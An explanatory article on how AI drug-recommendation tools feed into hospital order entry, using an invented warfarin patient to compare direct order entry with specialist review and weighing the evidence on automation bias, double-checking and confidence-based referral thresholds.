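# AI medication recommendations: direct order entry or specialist review first

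## How an AI drug suggestion becomes an order

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician advice about a particular patient. Hospital doctors mostly see this advice in the computerized provider order entry (CPOE) system, where they write and sign orders for drugs and tests. For years the software gave modest advice, such as a prefilled usual dose or a warning that two drugs should not be taken together. Newer tools recommend the drug itself, and some write the whole order so that the doctor only has to sign it.

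A hospital that uses an AI tool to recommend medication has to decide who must approve each order. If it allows direct entry, the suggestion becomes a draft order that the treating doctor, often a junior one, confirms alone. If it requires review, a senior doctor, specialist or pharmacist must approve the order before it takes effect.

### One patient, one bad suggestion

In this invented example, a 78-year-old woman on a medical ward takes warfarin, which slows clotting, because an irregular heartbeat puts her at risk of a stroke. Her doctors adjust the dose using her INR (international normalized ratio), a blood test result that rises as her blood clots more slowly. She now has a urinary infection. The hospital's AI tool uses her record to rank the possible antibiotics and puts trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole first.

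That drug treats many urinary infections well, but it is a poor choice for her because it raises her INR even though her warfarin dose is unchanged. *Warfarin and Antibiotics* (Vega, Smith and colleagues, 2023) describes two likely mechanisms. The antibiotic inhibits a liver enzyme that breaks down warfarin, and it disturbs the gut bacteria that make vitamin K, which clotting requires.

The Ontario study *Hemorrhage during warfarin therapy associated with cotrimoxazole* (another name for the same antibiotic) followed 134,637 older people on warfarin, of whom 2,151 were hospitalized with upper gut bleeding. Those patients' odds of having recently taken the antibiotic were 3.84 times those of matched controls. Nitrofurantoin, another common urinary antibiotic, showed no significant association, though its confidence interval (0.71 to 2.75) does not rule out a real risk.

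The suggestion is wrong here, but a doctor treating resistant bacteria might prescribe both drugs on purpose, lower the warfarin dose and test the INR often. Anyone who checks the order has to know which situation applies.

### From the record to the first dose

The patient-safety site of the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, in PSNet's *Computerized Provider Order Entry* (2019), divides the path of a drug into ordering, transcribing, dispensing and administration. Electronic entry largely absorbs the transcribing, and an AI tool adds steps at the front. For the example order the path looks like this:

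1. The software reads the record. If an outside clinic manages her warfarin and nobody has entered it, no later software check can find the interaction. Whoever takes her drug history can still repair this.
2. The tool shows its ranked list. The doctor can pick the second item, or ignore the list.
3. A click turns the top item into a draft with a dose, a route and a frequency. The doctor can edit or delete it, and an interaction warning may appear.
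4. The doctor signs. In the direct route this is the last point at which anyone has to agree with the choice of drug, and legal duties attach to the signature too.
5. A pharmacist checks for interactions and allergies and releases the drug.
6. A nurse matches drug, dose and patient, and can hold the dose and ring the doctor.

These steps offer many chances to stop a bad order, but some are weak. In usability tests that PSNet describes, clinicians easily bypassed safety steps. *Provider and pharmacist responses to warfarin drug–drug interaction alerts* points to alert fatigue and overrides as contributors to harm from warfarin. The timing of the pharmacist's check also varies by location. Where nurses can take common antibiotics from a ward cupboard, a patient may get the first dose before a pharmacist has reviewed the order.

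### Four kinds of tool

The oldest kind of suggestion is a warning about an order the doctor has already written. In the simulated system that Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues built for an experiment (*Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, 2017), the doctor could then remove the drug or override the warning and give a reason.

In practice, doctors seem to override many warnings or never see them. About 80% of doctors in Sweden had access to drug-interaction software that advised against combining warfarin with sulfamethoxazole. *Adherence to Guidelines for Avoiding Drug Interactions Associated with Warfarin* (Lindh, Andersson and Mannheimer, 2014) examined four months of dispensing to the country's whole adult population. Patients on warfarin had only 19% lower odds than other people of getting sulfamethoxazole rather than ciprofloxacin, the comparison antibiotic. For anti-inflammatory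 painkillers, which the software also warned about, the odds were 79% lower. Dispensing data cannot show whether the doctors did not know about the antibiotic interaction or knew and chose to monitor patients closely.

A doctor sees a ranked list before deciding, so the list can influence the choice more. *OG-Rank* (Singh, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a ranking system from the software company Oracle Health that scores 20 candidate orders for a consultation. *JEDA* (Singh, Saikia and colleagues, 2025) presents a companion system that searches for orders directly from the conversation between doctor and patient. In the paper's example, a patient mentions burning on urination, and the matching order is a urine test.

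Dose calculators work out the dose of a drug that has already been chosen. A calculator could correctly adjust trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole for a patient's kidney function even if the drug is the wrong antibiotic for her.

The newest kind is a language model that drafts the order. Epic's *AI for Clinicians* describes a feature that picks out orders discussed during a visit and queues them for the clinician to verify, edit and sign. This is the direct route, and Epic's records systems ran in more than 42% of US acute-care hospitals in 2024, according to figures reported by Healthcare Dive. Oracle's agent also proposes doses and tests based on the patient's history, prior orders and the physician's saved favourites, according to HLTH's *Oracle Health Clinical AI Agent Adds Automated Order Creation Features* (2026). If those favourites include trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole for urinary infections,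 the agent can present the doctor's own habit as a new recommendation.

### Agreement with past prescriptions

Researchers usually test whether a drug recommender makes good suggestions by hiding the drugs that past doctors prescribed and counting how many of them the software reproduces.

ARMED, a system from 2026, is a clear case. It gives a language model the patient's diagnoses, the prescriptions of similar past patients and any relevant earlier admissions of the same patient, and the model picks drug classes from a fixed list. Chung, Park and colleagues (2026), in *ARMED*, tested it on 1,000 admissions from MIMIC-IV, a large public set of anonymized hospital records. Their main score, F1, is computed for each admission and then averaged:

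F1 = 2 × (classes on both lists) / (classes suggested + classes recorded)

ARMED scored 0.51, the best of the methods compared, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the record. It recommended an average of 14.7 drug classes per admission, of which 7.1 were in the record, and missed another 5.5 that the record included.

Matching a past doctor's prescription doesn't show that a suggestion is correct, so the 7.1 matches may include mistakes and the 7.5 unmatched suggestions may include good choices. Suppose a past doctor gave a patient like the one on the ward trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole along with drugs from three other classes. A tool that repeats all four classes scores 1. A tool that repeats the other three but replaces trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole with nitrofurantoin, the safer choice, scores 2 × 3 / (4 + 4), or 0.75.

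The Swedish figures show that real records contain this pair. *MMM* (2025), a paper on another recommender, reports an interaction rate of 0.25 for doctors' own prescriptions in an older version of the same database, compared with 0.07 for SafeDrug, a model designed to avoid interactions. The answer key therefore contains many combinations that a safety check would question. Doctors manage many such interactions safely, so the rate does not mean that a quarter of drug pairs caused harm.

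ARMED's labels are also too broad for the example. They are classes at the third level of the international ATC drug code, which groups warfarin with heparin and apixaban as antithrombotic drugs, so a label cannot show that the patient takes warfarin, the drug that makes the antibiotic dangerous. Chung and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check interactions or establish that the recommendations were appropriate or safe, and that the output contains no specific drugs or doses.

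Other work supports this. *RxEval* (2026) criticizes the usual method for merging every prescription of an admission into one set and discarding laboratory values and notes, so that it would ignore a high INR on the day of the order. In *Self-Evolving Dual-Role Deliberation for Medication Recommendation from Clinical Records*, Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) found that the raw output of an older model, GAMENet, listed practically the same 25 drugs for nearly all of 100 patients. Its F1 was 0.455, compared with 0.463 for the best of the older models.

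Order-ranking tools have the same problem, since the correct order in OG-Rank's test is whichever one the clinician signed. The test included only cases where the signed order was among the 20 candidates. The top-ranked order matched the signed one in 45% of cases on the fast setting and 56% when the model could reason at length over unclear lists.

Having a clinician review each case is slow. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) had an experienced clinician judge every case by hand, because the coded records could not be used to tell which patients had a medication problem. Patients' medication changed within three months after 30.8% of the reviews coded as finding a problem and 30.2% of those coded as finding none.

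Agreement with past doctors is still some evidence that a suggestion is good, since most of what they prescribed was presumably sensible. But a hospital choosing between direct order entry and specialist review needs to know how often the top suggestion would harm a patient, and an F1 score does not measure that.

### Automation bias

A bad suggestion is a risk mainly because of automation bias, which means relying on automated advice instead of searching for and weighing information oneself. For example, a doctor on the ward might see trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole at the top of the list and sign the order without opening the patient's drug chart.

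A doctor who signs an AI-drafted order can make two kinds of error, possibly both in the same order. A commission error is acting on wrong advice, such as ordering the wrong antibiotic because the tool ranked it first. An omission error is missing a problem or a needed treatment because the system did not mention it. For example, the doctor may overlook the patient's warfarin because no interaction warning appears, or may not order a repeat INR test because the draft does not include one.

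Studies define these errors slightly differently. In the experiment by Lyell and colleagues, the tool issued warnings, so a commission error meant leaving out a safe drug after a false alarm. The medical students in the experiment often made both omission and commission errors. People may not be equally likely to follow a false alarm, which leaves a patient untreated, and a bad ranking, which gives the patient a harmful drug.

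The 2026 paper *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* uses a narrower definition, in which wrong advice must replace a correct independent judgement. By that definition, the example counts only if the doctor would have chosen better without the software. Swedish doctors seldom avoided this pair, so some would not have chosen better. Without a comparison group of doctors working unaided, researchers would attribute those doctors' errors to the software too.

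### Junior, senior, specialist

In the UK, a new graduate works for two years as a foundation doctor (F1, then F2) and then trains in a specialty for several more. Trainees in the later stages are still called registrars. After training, a doctor normally becomes a consultant, the senior doctor with overall responsibility for the patient. Doctors in training were called "junior doctors" until 2024, when the official term became "resident doctor".

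In American hospitals, doctors are interns in their first year after medical school and then become residents. Some residents go on to be fellows in a subspecialty, and the fully trained doctor in charge is the attending physician. A British resident may have ten years of practice, while an American resident seldom has more than seven. The term "consultant" is even more confusing. In Britain it is a grade that the patient's own doctor may hold, while in the US it usually means a doctor from another field whom the team has asked for advice.

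Research papers add their own limits. For example, the participants in Lyell and colleagues' study were still a year or two away from becoming doctors.

"Specialist" is an even looser term. For the woman on warfarin, it could mean the consultant or attending on her own team, who knows her best. It could also mean a microbiologist or infectious-disease doctor, who knows which antibiotics still work locally, a haematologist, who knows clotting, or a pharmacist, who is not a doctor but checks for drug interactions every day.

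Senior clinicians do not always have the relevant knowledge. In the Swedish data, specialist-care prescribers avoided the pair only slightly more than primary-care prescribers did (odds ratios of 0.77 and 0.87, with overlapping intervals). An order sent to "a senior" for review may therefore reach someone who would have written the same order.

### The four workflows

Two other routes combine parts of the direct route and the review route. In later review, the order takes effect at once and a specialist checks it afterwards. In selective referral, only orders that meet a set condition, such as high risk or low confidence, go to a specialist before taking effect.

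| Workflow | Who sees the order before it takes effect | Who sees it afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route | The junior doctor only | The pharmacist and nurse, in their routine checks |
| Review route | The junior doctor, then a senior doctor, specialist or pharmacist, who must approve it | The nurse, once the approval comes through |
| Later review | The junior doctor only | The nurse that evening; a specialist or pharmacist the next morning |
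| Selective referral | The junior doctor, and a specialist if the order meets the condition | The same people as in the direct route, if it does not |

The first two rows are less distinct in practice. A hospital that requires a pharmacist to verify every order before the first dose already has a kind of review route. How useful that check is depends on whether the pharmacist sees the warfarin and the latest INR, or only a drug name and a dose.

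Waiting for approval can delay treatment that patients need. *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (Strom, Schinnar and Aberra, 2010) reports a trial of a warning that all but blocked doctors from prescribing warfarin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole together. The warning prevented far more of these orders than a milder one did, but the trial ended early because several patients waited too long for a drug they needed.

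Reviewing the order later avoids the wait, and the warfarin example suits this approach unusually well. Vega and colleagues cite a study of patients on warfarin that tracked hospital admissions for gut bleeding after they started the antibiotic. The odds ratio was 1.46 in the first five days and peaked at 2.54 between days six and ten, so a pharmacist who changes the drug the next morning is probably in time. If the tool had suggested penicillin for a patient with a severe penicillin allergy, the next morning could be too late.

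Under selective referral, the referral condition determines which orders a specialist reviews. A rule that refers any new drug known to interact with warfarin would hold the example order. A rule based on the tool's own confidence might not, because a model can assign high confidence to a bad answer, particularly one that was common in past prescriptions. OG-Rank already measures how evenly its scores are spread across the 20 candidates, and such a rule could use that measure. When the spread passes a fixed threshold, as it did for 45% of lists, the system runs a slower ranking with a written rationale. A hospital could use the same threshold to decide when to call a pharmacist, but it would not trigger a call if trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole scored far above the other 19 candidates.

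## What each added check can prevent and what it costs

A second approval stops some of the bad orders that the first doctor signs. It also delays every order, and sometimes the specialist rejects a good one. A small model helps work out when the second approval is worth requiring.

### A model of checking

The model needs four quantities:

- w is the share of the tool's suggestions that are wrong.
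- c is the catch rate, the share of wrong suggestions that a reviewer stops or corrects. The treating doctor's rate is c₁. The specialist's rate, c₂, counts only the errors that the treating doctor missed.
- f is the false-rejection rate, the share of sound suggestions that a reviewer refuses or changes for the worse (f₁ for the treating doctor, f₂ for the specialist).
- d is the average harm from making an order wait for approval.

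To put everything on one scale, let H be the average harm when a wrong order reaches a patient and h the average harm from a false rejection. The expected harm per order is then:

One reviewer: w(1 − c₁)H + (1 − w)f₁h

Two reviewers: w(1 − c₁)(1 − c₂)H + (1 − w)[f₁ + (1 − f₁)f₂]h + d

Subtracting one from the other gives the condition for a second review to be worth having:

w(1 − c₁)c₂H > (1 − w)(1 − f₁)f₂h + d

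The left side is the harm the specialist prevents, and the right side is the harm the specialist adds. The model assumes that whoever stops a wrong order replaces it with a good one. It leaves out staff time, though a hospital could add that to d if it is willing to express it in the same units.

As a hypothetical example, suppose the tool makes 1,000 suggestions and 40 are wrong. The treating doctor catches half of the wrong ones, which leaves 20. For simplicity, assume the doctor never rejects a sound one. A specialist who catches 70% of the remaining 20 leaves 6. A specialist who is misled by the same cases as the doctor catches only 30% and leaves 14. Either specialist also rejects 5% of the 960 sound suggestions, which adds 48 needless changes.

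The better specialist therefore makes 62 rejections, of which 14 (23%) are correct, compared with 6 of 54 (11%) for the misled specialist.

The review can still be worthwhile, because a wrong order can do far more harm than a needless change. If waiting did no harm, the better specialist would be worth having whenever a wrong order was more than 3.4 times as harmful as a needless change (48/14). For the misled specialist, the ratio would have to be above 8. If the ratio is 10, the better specialist's net benefit equals preventing 9.2 harmful orders per 1,000, and the review is worthwhile as long as the delays do less harm in total than those orders would. The misled specialist's net benefit is 1.2, so quite small delays would cancel it.

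With f₁ at zero, the share of rejections that are correct is:

w(1 − c₁)c₂ / [w(1 − c₁)c₂ + (1 − w)f₂]

This share falls as the tool improves, since the specialist has fewer errors to find among nearly the same number of sound suggestions.

| Wrong suggestions per 1,000 | Needless changes | Correct rejections, specialist who catches 70% | Correct rejections, specialist who catches 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
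| 100 | 45 | 44% | 25% |
| 40 | 48 | 23% | 11% |
| 10 | 49.5 | 7% | 3% |
| 4 | 49.8 | 3% | 1% |

In the last row, about 36 of every 37 rejections by the better specialist are mistakes, so a junior doctor would have good reason to start disputing the rejections. In practice, a specialist would probably notice how rarely the tool is wrong and reject less often. That would lower f₂, but probably c₂ too.

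### Why the second check is seldom independent

A specialist's catch rate from a separate test can be used as c₂ in the formula only if the specialist is equally good at catching the errors the treating doctor catches and the errors the treating doctor misses. Suppose a specialist reviews 40 wrong suggestions in a test and catches 26, or 65%. If the treating doctor would stop 20 of the 40 on the ward, all obvious errors that the specialist also caught, the specialist adds only 6 catches among the other 20, so c₂ is 30%.

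One reason for the overlap is that both reviewers read the same record, so neither would see warfarin that nobody had entered.

Specialist review is also prone to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. The specialist receives a signed order instead of being asked what to prescribe, and the signature looks like evidence that someone has already thought about it. Rank can make this worse. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* that junior nurses may hesitate to question a dose that a senior nurse has prepared. A pharmacist who has to approve a consultant's order may hesitate too.

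People also take less care when they share a task, which psychologists call social loafing. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two experiments in which participants had to cross-check an automated system while doing other tasks. Those who worked with a partner and expected only the team's result to count made fewer cross-checks and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Together, the partners did no better than one person. When participants expected feedback on their own performance, they checked about as well as people working alone, and the team did better than one person.

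Loafing can also affect the treating doctor, who knows that a specialist will review the order later. In the example, if the misled specialist joins and the treating doctor's catch rate drops from 50% to below 29%, the two together let through more than the 20 errors the doctor would have let through alone. This can't happen with the better specialist, who would let through only 12 errors even if the treating doctor caught none.

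### What research on double-checking medicines found

Most of the direct evidence on second checks comes from nursing, where many hospitals require a colleague to verify a dose before a nurse gives it. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019) reviewed 13 studies and found insufficient evidence that double-checking is more effective than a single check. Of the three good-quality studies, one linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no association and one only measured whether nurses followed the policy. None of the 13 looked at changes in harm to patients.

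Where studies did find a benefit, it was fairly small. An older comparison cited in *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* found 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses with double-checking and 2.98 with single-checking, but the researchers doubted that this 29% reduction mattered clinically. In the simulation reported in *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018), 33% of the double-checking group found the planted errors, compared with 9% of the single-checking group. The second check therefore reduced misses by about 27%, but most pairs still missed the errors.

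The most informative trial is a recent Australian simulation in which nurses checked medicines with planted errors, either alone or in pairs who had to check independently. *Outdated, overused and ineffective* (Westbrook, 2026), which argues that hospitals should end mandatory double checks, reports that nurses were 10% less likely to detect an error when working in pairs. This figure seems to refer to each nurse's own performance, because the pairs together found 78% of the errors and single nurses found 66%.

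Adding a second nurse reduced the share of errors missed from 34% to 22%, or by about a third. If each nurse in a pair had checked as well as a lone nurse, and their misses had been unrelated, the pair would have missed only about 11%. The benefit came from experienced nurses, who found 63% of errors alone and 83% in pairs. Nurses with less than five years' experience found 73% alone and 67% in pairs, a difference that could be due to chance.

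In these three results, a second check prevented 27% to 34% of the remaining errors, which is close to the figure for the misled specialist in the example. A specialist may be able to prevent more, because a haematologist or pharmacist may know something about the drug that the treating doctor does not. A second nurse has roughly the same knowledge as the first and compares a dose with a prescription.

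Double checks do worse on ordinary wards than in simulations. Westbrook and colleagues watched 298 nurses give more than 5,100 doses in a children's hospital whose policy required independent double checks for nearly 70% of them. Only 1% of the checks were independent, and in 93% the nurses shared information as they went. The researchers found no association between these required checks and fewer or less severe errors. When double-checking was optional, the doses nurses chose to double-check had fewer errors (odds ratio 0.71). Because the nurses chose which doses to check, other differences between the doses may explain this result, but it is consistent with the idea that a few well-chosen checks are better than many routine ones.

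In *Evaluating independent double checks in the pediatric intensive care unit* (2024), Konwinski, Steenland and Miller studied what happened when a unit stopped requiring the checks. Westbrook reports that errors, length of stay and deaths in hospital did not rise in data covering 40 months and 4,417 children. A study of a single unit could still miss a small rise in rare, serious errors.

Each check also takes six to nine minutes, according to Westbrook. If the older study's difference of 0.86 errors per 1,000 doses held today, preventing one error would take roughly 120 to 170 hours of nurses' time.

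### Sending only some orders to the specialist

Suppose the hospital uses selective referral, and 200 of the 1,000 orders in the example meet the condition and contain 16 of the 20 remaining errors. The better specialist catches 70% of those 16 errors and rejects 5% of the 184 sound orders.

| | Direct route | Review of every order | Selective referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders that wait | 0 | 1,000 | 200 |
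| Errors the specialist catches | 0 | 14 | 11.2 |
| Errors that get through | 20 | 6 | 8.8 |
| Needless changes by the specialist | 0 | 48 | 9.2 |
| Share of rejections that are correct | – | 23% | 55% |

Selective referral keeps 80% of the benefit of full review with a fifth of the waiting. If a wrong order is ten times as harmful as a needless change, selective referral is better than full review even when waiting does no harm. Reviewing the other 800 orders would catch 2.8 more errors but add 38.8 needless changes, which together do as much harm as 3.9 errors.

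All of this depends on referring 16 of the 20 errors. A random 200 orders would contain only 4. *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (2026) reports a measurement from another field. Its system sent 27.7% of its outputs to review, and those contained about 60% of the errors, or roughly 861. The paper assumes that reviewers would correct 70% of these errors, or 603, but has no clinician data to support that rate.

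### Setting the threshold

The condition for a second review also works for a single order. Let p be the chance that an order is still wrong after the treating doctor has signed it. The specialist should see it if:

p > (f₂h + d) / (c₂H + f₂h)

Engineers have studied this kind of trade-off since Chow's work in 1970. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) reviews that history in its survey of systems that can reject their own predictions for a stated penalty.

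Suppose a wrong order causes 100 units of harm, a needless change 10 and a wait 1. Under the formula, the better specialist should then review any order with more than a 2.1% chance of being wrong. For the misled specialist, the threshold rises to 4.9%, because a weaker reviewer is less often worth waiting for. If a wrong order would cause 1,000 units of harm, as with a drug that can easily kill, the better specialist's threshold drops to 0.2%. If a wrong order instead causes the original 100 units but the patient is so ill that a wait causes 20, that threshold rises to 29%. One fixed threshold for the whole hospital can't be right for all these cases.

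Software has to estimate p, usually from the tool's own confidence. *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care* (Rajesh, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest prescribing example, MANANA, a system built for children with epilepsy in Uganda. A language model reads the clinic notes and proposes three regimens from a list of ten drugs. It learns by comparing its proposals with what doctors prescribed for 50 patients and writing the lessons into its instructions. After 15 rounds, the researchers keep the five versions of the instructions that did best on another 20 patients.

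The confidence score is a weighted average across these five versions, with more weight on the better ones. Each version gives 0.85 to its first choice, 0.11 to its second and 0.04 to its third. A regimen that all five rank first scores 0.85, and can score higher only if some versions list the same drugs again in second or third place.

Rajesh and colleagues tested the score on two groups of patients at clinics with specialist paediatric neurologists. "Agreement" in the table means the top suggestion contained exactly the drugs the treating doctor chose.

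| Suggestions not referred | Group A: share of cases | Group A: agreement | Group B: share of cases | Group B: agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 70% | 100% | 75% |
| Confidence 0.85 or more | 56% | 86% | 56% | 92% |
| Confidence 0.90 or more | 33% | 94% | 40% | 96% |
| Confidence 0.95 or more | 14% | 97% | 18% | 99% |

The score clearly helps identify disagreements. With a threshold of 0.85, the specialist would see 44% of the cases, which would include about 74% of the disagreements in group A and 82% in group B. The example above assumed that a similar share of the errors would fall in only 20% of the orders. The comparison is loose because disagreements are much more common here than errors were in the example.

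At the same threshold of 0.85, the unreferred suggestions also differed from the doctor's choice more often in group A (14% of cases) than in group B (8%). A hospital that copied the threshold from elsewhere would not know which rate to expect. It would have to collect its own cases, choose a threshold using some of them and test it on the rest. Rajesh and colleagues chose theirs after the fact to show the trade-off. They write that a clinic would need to fix the threshold before use and recheck it as its patients change, and that the system is not validated for autonomous prescribing.

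A recommendation can differ from the doctor's choice without being an error. Two neurologists reviewed the output of a simpler version of the system for 60 visits by 20 patients. They accepted the output in 104 of 120 judgements, even though the researchers had picked 13 of the patients because the model's prediction was wrong by the usual measure.

Some systems hide an uncertain suggestion and ask the clinician to decide without it. Simulations usually assume that clinicians then perform as they would have without AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this assumption in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025). They asked 259 US clinicians to choose treatments for written cases of patients with acute breathing failure, and the AI predicted which of three conditions each patient had. For the conditions it mostly got wrong, clinicians made the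 right treatment decision 62% of the time without AI, 50% when they saw its predictions and 55% when they saw a message that the model deferred to them.

The message brought unneeded treatments back to the usual level, but clinicians left out 42% of the needed treatments, compared with 31% without AI. They may have taken the missing prediction to mean that the patient did not have the condition, even though each had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this. In an exploratory comparison, omissions rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such tools and by 2 points among those who had. In this study the case went back to the same clinician, so the effect on a specialist receiving a referral is unknown. Showing the specialist the hidden suggestion might avoid these omissions but would bring back the anchoring.

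### When the tool is confidently wrong

MANANA's score depends on how consistently five versions of one model give the same answer. If the model has learned something false, all five may give the same wrong answer, and the specialist would never see the case.

*Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) measured how often a model gives the same wrong answer every time on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. A small language model answered each question eight times. All eight answers agreed on 746 questions, and on 100 of those (13.4%) they were wrong. On a harder, expert-level set, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong. Larger models would probably make fewer mistakes, but a score based on agreement cannot separate unanimous wrong answers from unanimous correct ones, because both get the same score.

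This problem may be worse in prescribing than in exams. The errors that get past the treating doctor are those that look plausible to a doctor, and a tool that learned from doctors' past prescriptions is likely to give the same orders high confidence. Suppose the tool's confidence is low enough to trigger referral for only 8 of the 20 remaining errors in the example, instead of 16. The better specialist then catches 5.6 of them and 14.4 get through, which is slightly worse than having the misled specialist review everything.

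Wang and colleagues tried to expose such errors by searching for evidence against the unanimous answer and letting the model answer again. Wrong answers changed 14.0% to 26.5% of the time and correct ones 3.3% to 5.5%, so the test helps, but it left most wrong answers unchanged. They also checked whether the explanations behind the eight answers supported one another. They then used a statistical test to set a threshold on the combined score that keeps the error rate among accepted answers within a chosen limit, with a stated probability. With the limit at 15%, the system accepted 55% of the unanimous answers, and 9.0% of the accepted answers were wrong. The guarantee holds only if future questions resemble those used to set the threshold, and they may not if a hospital's patients, its drugs or the tool itself change.

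A rule based on possible harm, such as referring any new drug that interacts with warfarin, applies no matter how confident the tool is. When the possible harm (H in the formula) is large, a review is justified even if p is very small.

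## Simulated prescribing with correct and incorrect advice

How much a specialist can add depends on c₁, the share of wrong suggestions that the treating doctor catches alone. Hospital records give a poor estimate of c₁ because wrong orders that go unnoticed can't be counted. In a simulation, researchers write the errors into the cases, so they know how many got through. They can also test how people do without the software. The participants in the experiments below worked alone, as a doctor does in the direct route.

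### Correct warnings, wrong warnings and no warnings

The fullest evidence on drug orders comes from the experiment by Lyell and colleagues, in which 120 medical students each worked through nine invented cases. Each case gave a short history and a list of drugs to prescribe, much like the list a junior doctor enters when admitting a patient. Only one drug on each list was dangerous for that patient. A clinical pharmacist rated the error of prescribing it as potentially lethal in one case, serious in five and significant in three.

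In three cases, the software warned only about the dangerous drug. In another three, it missed the dangerous drug and raised a false alarm about a safe one. In the remaining three, the software was off, and the students knew it. They could open a standard drug reference at any time. The researchers told them that the warnings were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should always double-check and trust the reference if it disagreed with the software.

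| | No warnings | Correct warnings | Wrong warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission errors (prescribed the dangerous drug) | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Commission errors (left out a safe drug) | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |
| All prescribing errors | 320 | 132 | 597 |

Correct warnings reduced total errors by 58.8%, and wrong warnings increased them by 86.6%. The totals also include the students' own slips, mostly copying errors.

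The 86.6% increase probably overstates the effect because it compares raw counts from unequal numbers of cases. The counts seem to leave out cases in which a planned interruption never happened, which removes 36 cases without warnings but only 4 with wrong warnings. Per case, the increase was about 70%.

False alarms caused most of the increase in errors. Compared with no warnings, wrong warnings led to 205 more commission errors and 118 more omission errors. The omission errors are probably more worrying, because the researchers had chosen drugs that those patients should never get.

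Without warnings, the students caught 51% of the dangerous drugs, close to the 50% that the worked example assumed for the treating doctor. When the software was on but missed the drug, they caught 22%. If the treating doctor's catch rate, c₁, were that low, about 31 of the example's 40 wrong suggestions would get past them instead of 20. The review would be worth more, because the better specialist, still catching 70%, would stop 22 errors instead of 14.

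The experiment is only loosely comparable to direct order entry. In the experiment, the dangerous drug came from the list in the case history and the software failed to flag it, whereas in direct order entry the software would have proposed the drug. Doctors might trust an AI draft more or less than a list in a case history.

Some students overrode correct warnings. They often justified this by naming the condition the drug was meant to treat or writing that the patient took it regularly. A doctor could similarly override a warning about taking trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole with warfarin by writing that it treats urinary infections, which is true but doesn't address the bleeding risk.

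The researchers also tested whether interruptions or longer cases made automation bias worse, and found no effect of either. They interrupted students with a dose calculation in some cases and listed eight drugs instead of three in others. When the warnings were wrong, students prescribed the dangerous drug in 79.2% of the short cases, 79.3% of the interrupted ones and 75.0% of the long ones. They followed the false alarm in 69.2%, 59.5% and 64.2%, respectively.

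A busy ward could still make a difference. The long cases may not have been much harder than the short ones, since students without warnings missed 48.3% of the dangerous drugs in the long cases and 45.8% in the short ones. After an interruption, the half-finished order was still on the screen to remind students where they were. The researchers had also chosen the sample size to detect differences of 25 percentage points or more, so the experiment could easily have missed a smaller effect.

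### What the students looked up

The software recorded every time a student opened the drug reference. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019), in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, used these records to study why the wrong warnings led to so many prescribing errors. They left out the interrupted cases but analysed the same 120 students, so their paper is not an independent replication.

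Without warnings, students opened the entry for the dangerous drug in 47.1% of cases. They opened it in 44.2% of cases when the software correctly flagged the drug, but in only 15.4% when the software missed it. When the software wrongly flagged the safe drug, students opened that drug's entry in 48.9% of cases. Students using the software still checked drugs, but mainly the ones it had flagged.

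Students also spent less time checking the reference when they had warnings. In cases where they opened it, they spent about 34% of their time reading it when they had no warnings, 27% with wrong warnings and 18% with correct ones. Reading less does no harm when the warnings are right, but the reference is the student's main chance of finding out that they are wrong.

| | Opened the drug's entry | Did not open it |
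|---|---|---|
| Missed the dangerous drug, no warnings | 35.4% | 57.5% |
| Missed the dangerous drug, wrong warnings | 45.9% | 82.8% |
| Obeyed the false alarm | 45.9% | 82.8% |

(The last two rows match by coincidence.)

In the uninterrupted cases, wrong warnings raised the share of dangerous drugs missed from 47% to 77%. These figures also allow a rough estimate of how much of that increase came from students opening fewer entries. If the students had opened the right entry as often as they did without warnings, but had still missed errors at the rates in the second row, they would have missed 65%. Opening the right entry less often therefore accounts for about 12 of the 30 percentage points. Using the rates in the first row instead gives only 7 points.

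Most of the increase therefore has another cause. Students often missed the danger with the right page open, which psychologists call looking but not seeing. In an earlier analysis of the same experiment, Lyell and colleagues found that students who prescribed the dangerous drug were under less mental load than those who caught it, which they take as a sign that the students who missed it were putting in less effort. They found no such difference for false alarms.

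Lyell and colleagues think it very likely that checking less caused errors. But students chose whether to look things up, and those who did may have been more careful or already suspicious of the drug. Some of the benefit in the table may be due to that care or suspicion rather than to the reference.

Nearly half the students who opened the right entry in the drug reference still made the error when the software was wrong, so a hospital can't expect much from a rule that doctors must open the reference before signing. Lyell and colleagues note that other attempts to reduce automation bias, including training and prompts to verify, have had little success.

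A specialist, such as a pharmacist, who reviews the order on the same screen with no warning next to the antibiotic may also be less likely to look it up, which would lower c₂.

### Warnings that interrupt

The design of a warning also affects how many errors a doctor catches. Scott, Shah and colleagues (2011), in *Making electronic prescribing alerts more effective*, gave 24 junior doctors 30 simulated prescribing tasks each. Each task randomly showed the doctor a warning box that interrupted the work, a warning that did not interrupt it, or no warning.

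The odds of a prescribing error were 11.6 times lower with an interrupting warning than with none (95% confidence interval 6.0 to 22.3). They were 3.2 times lower with a non-interrupting warning than with none (1.9 to 5.3).

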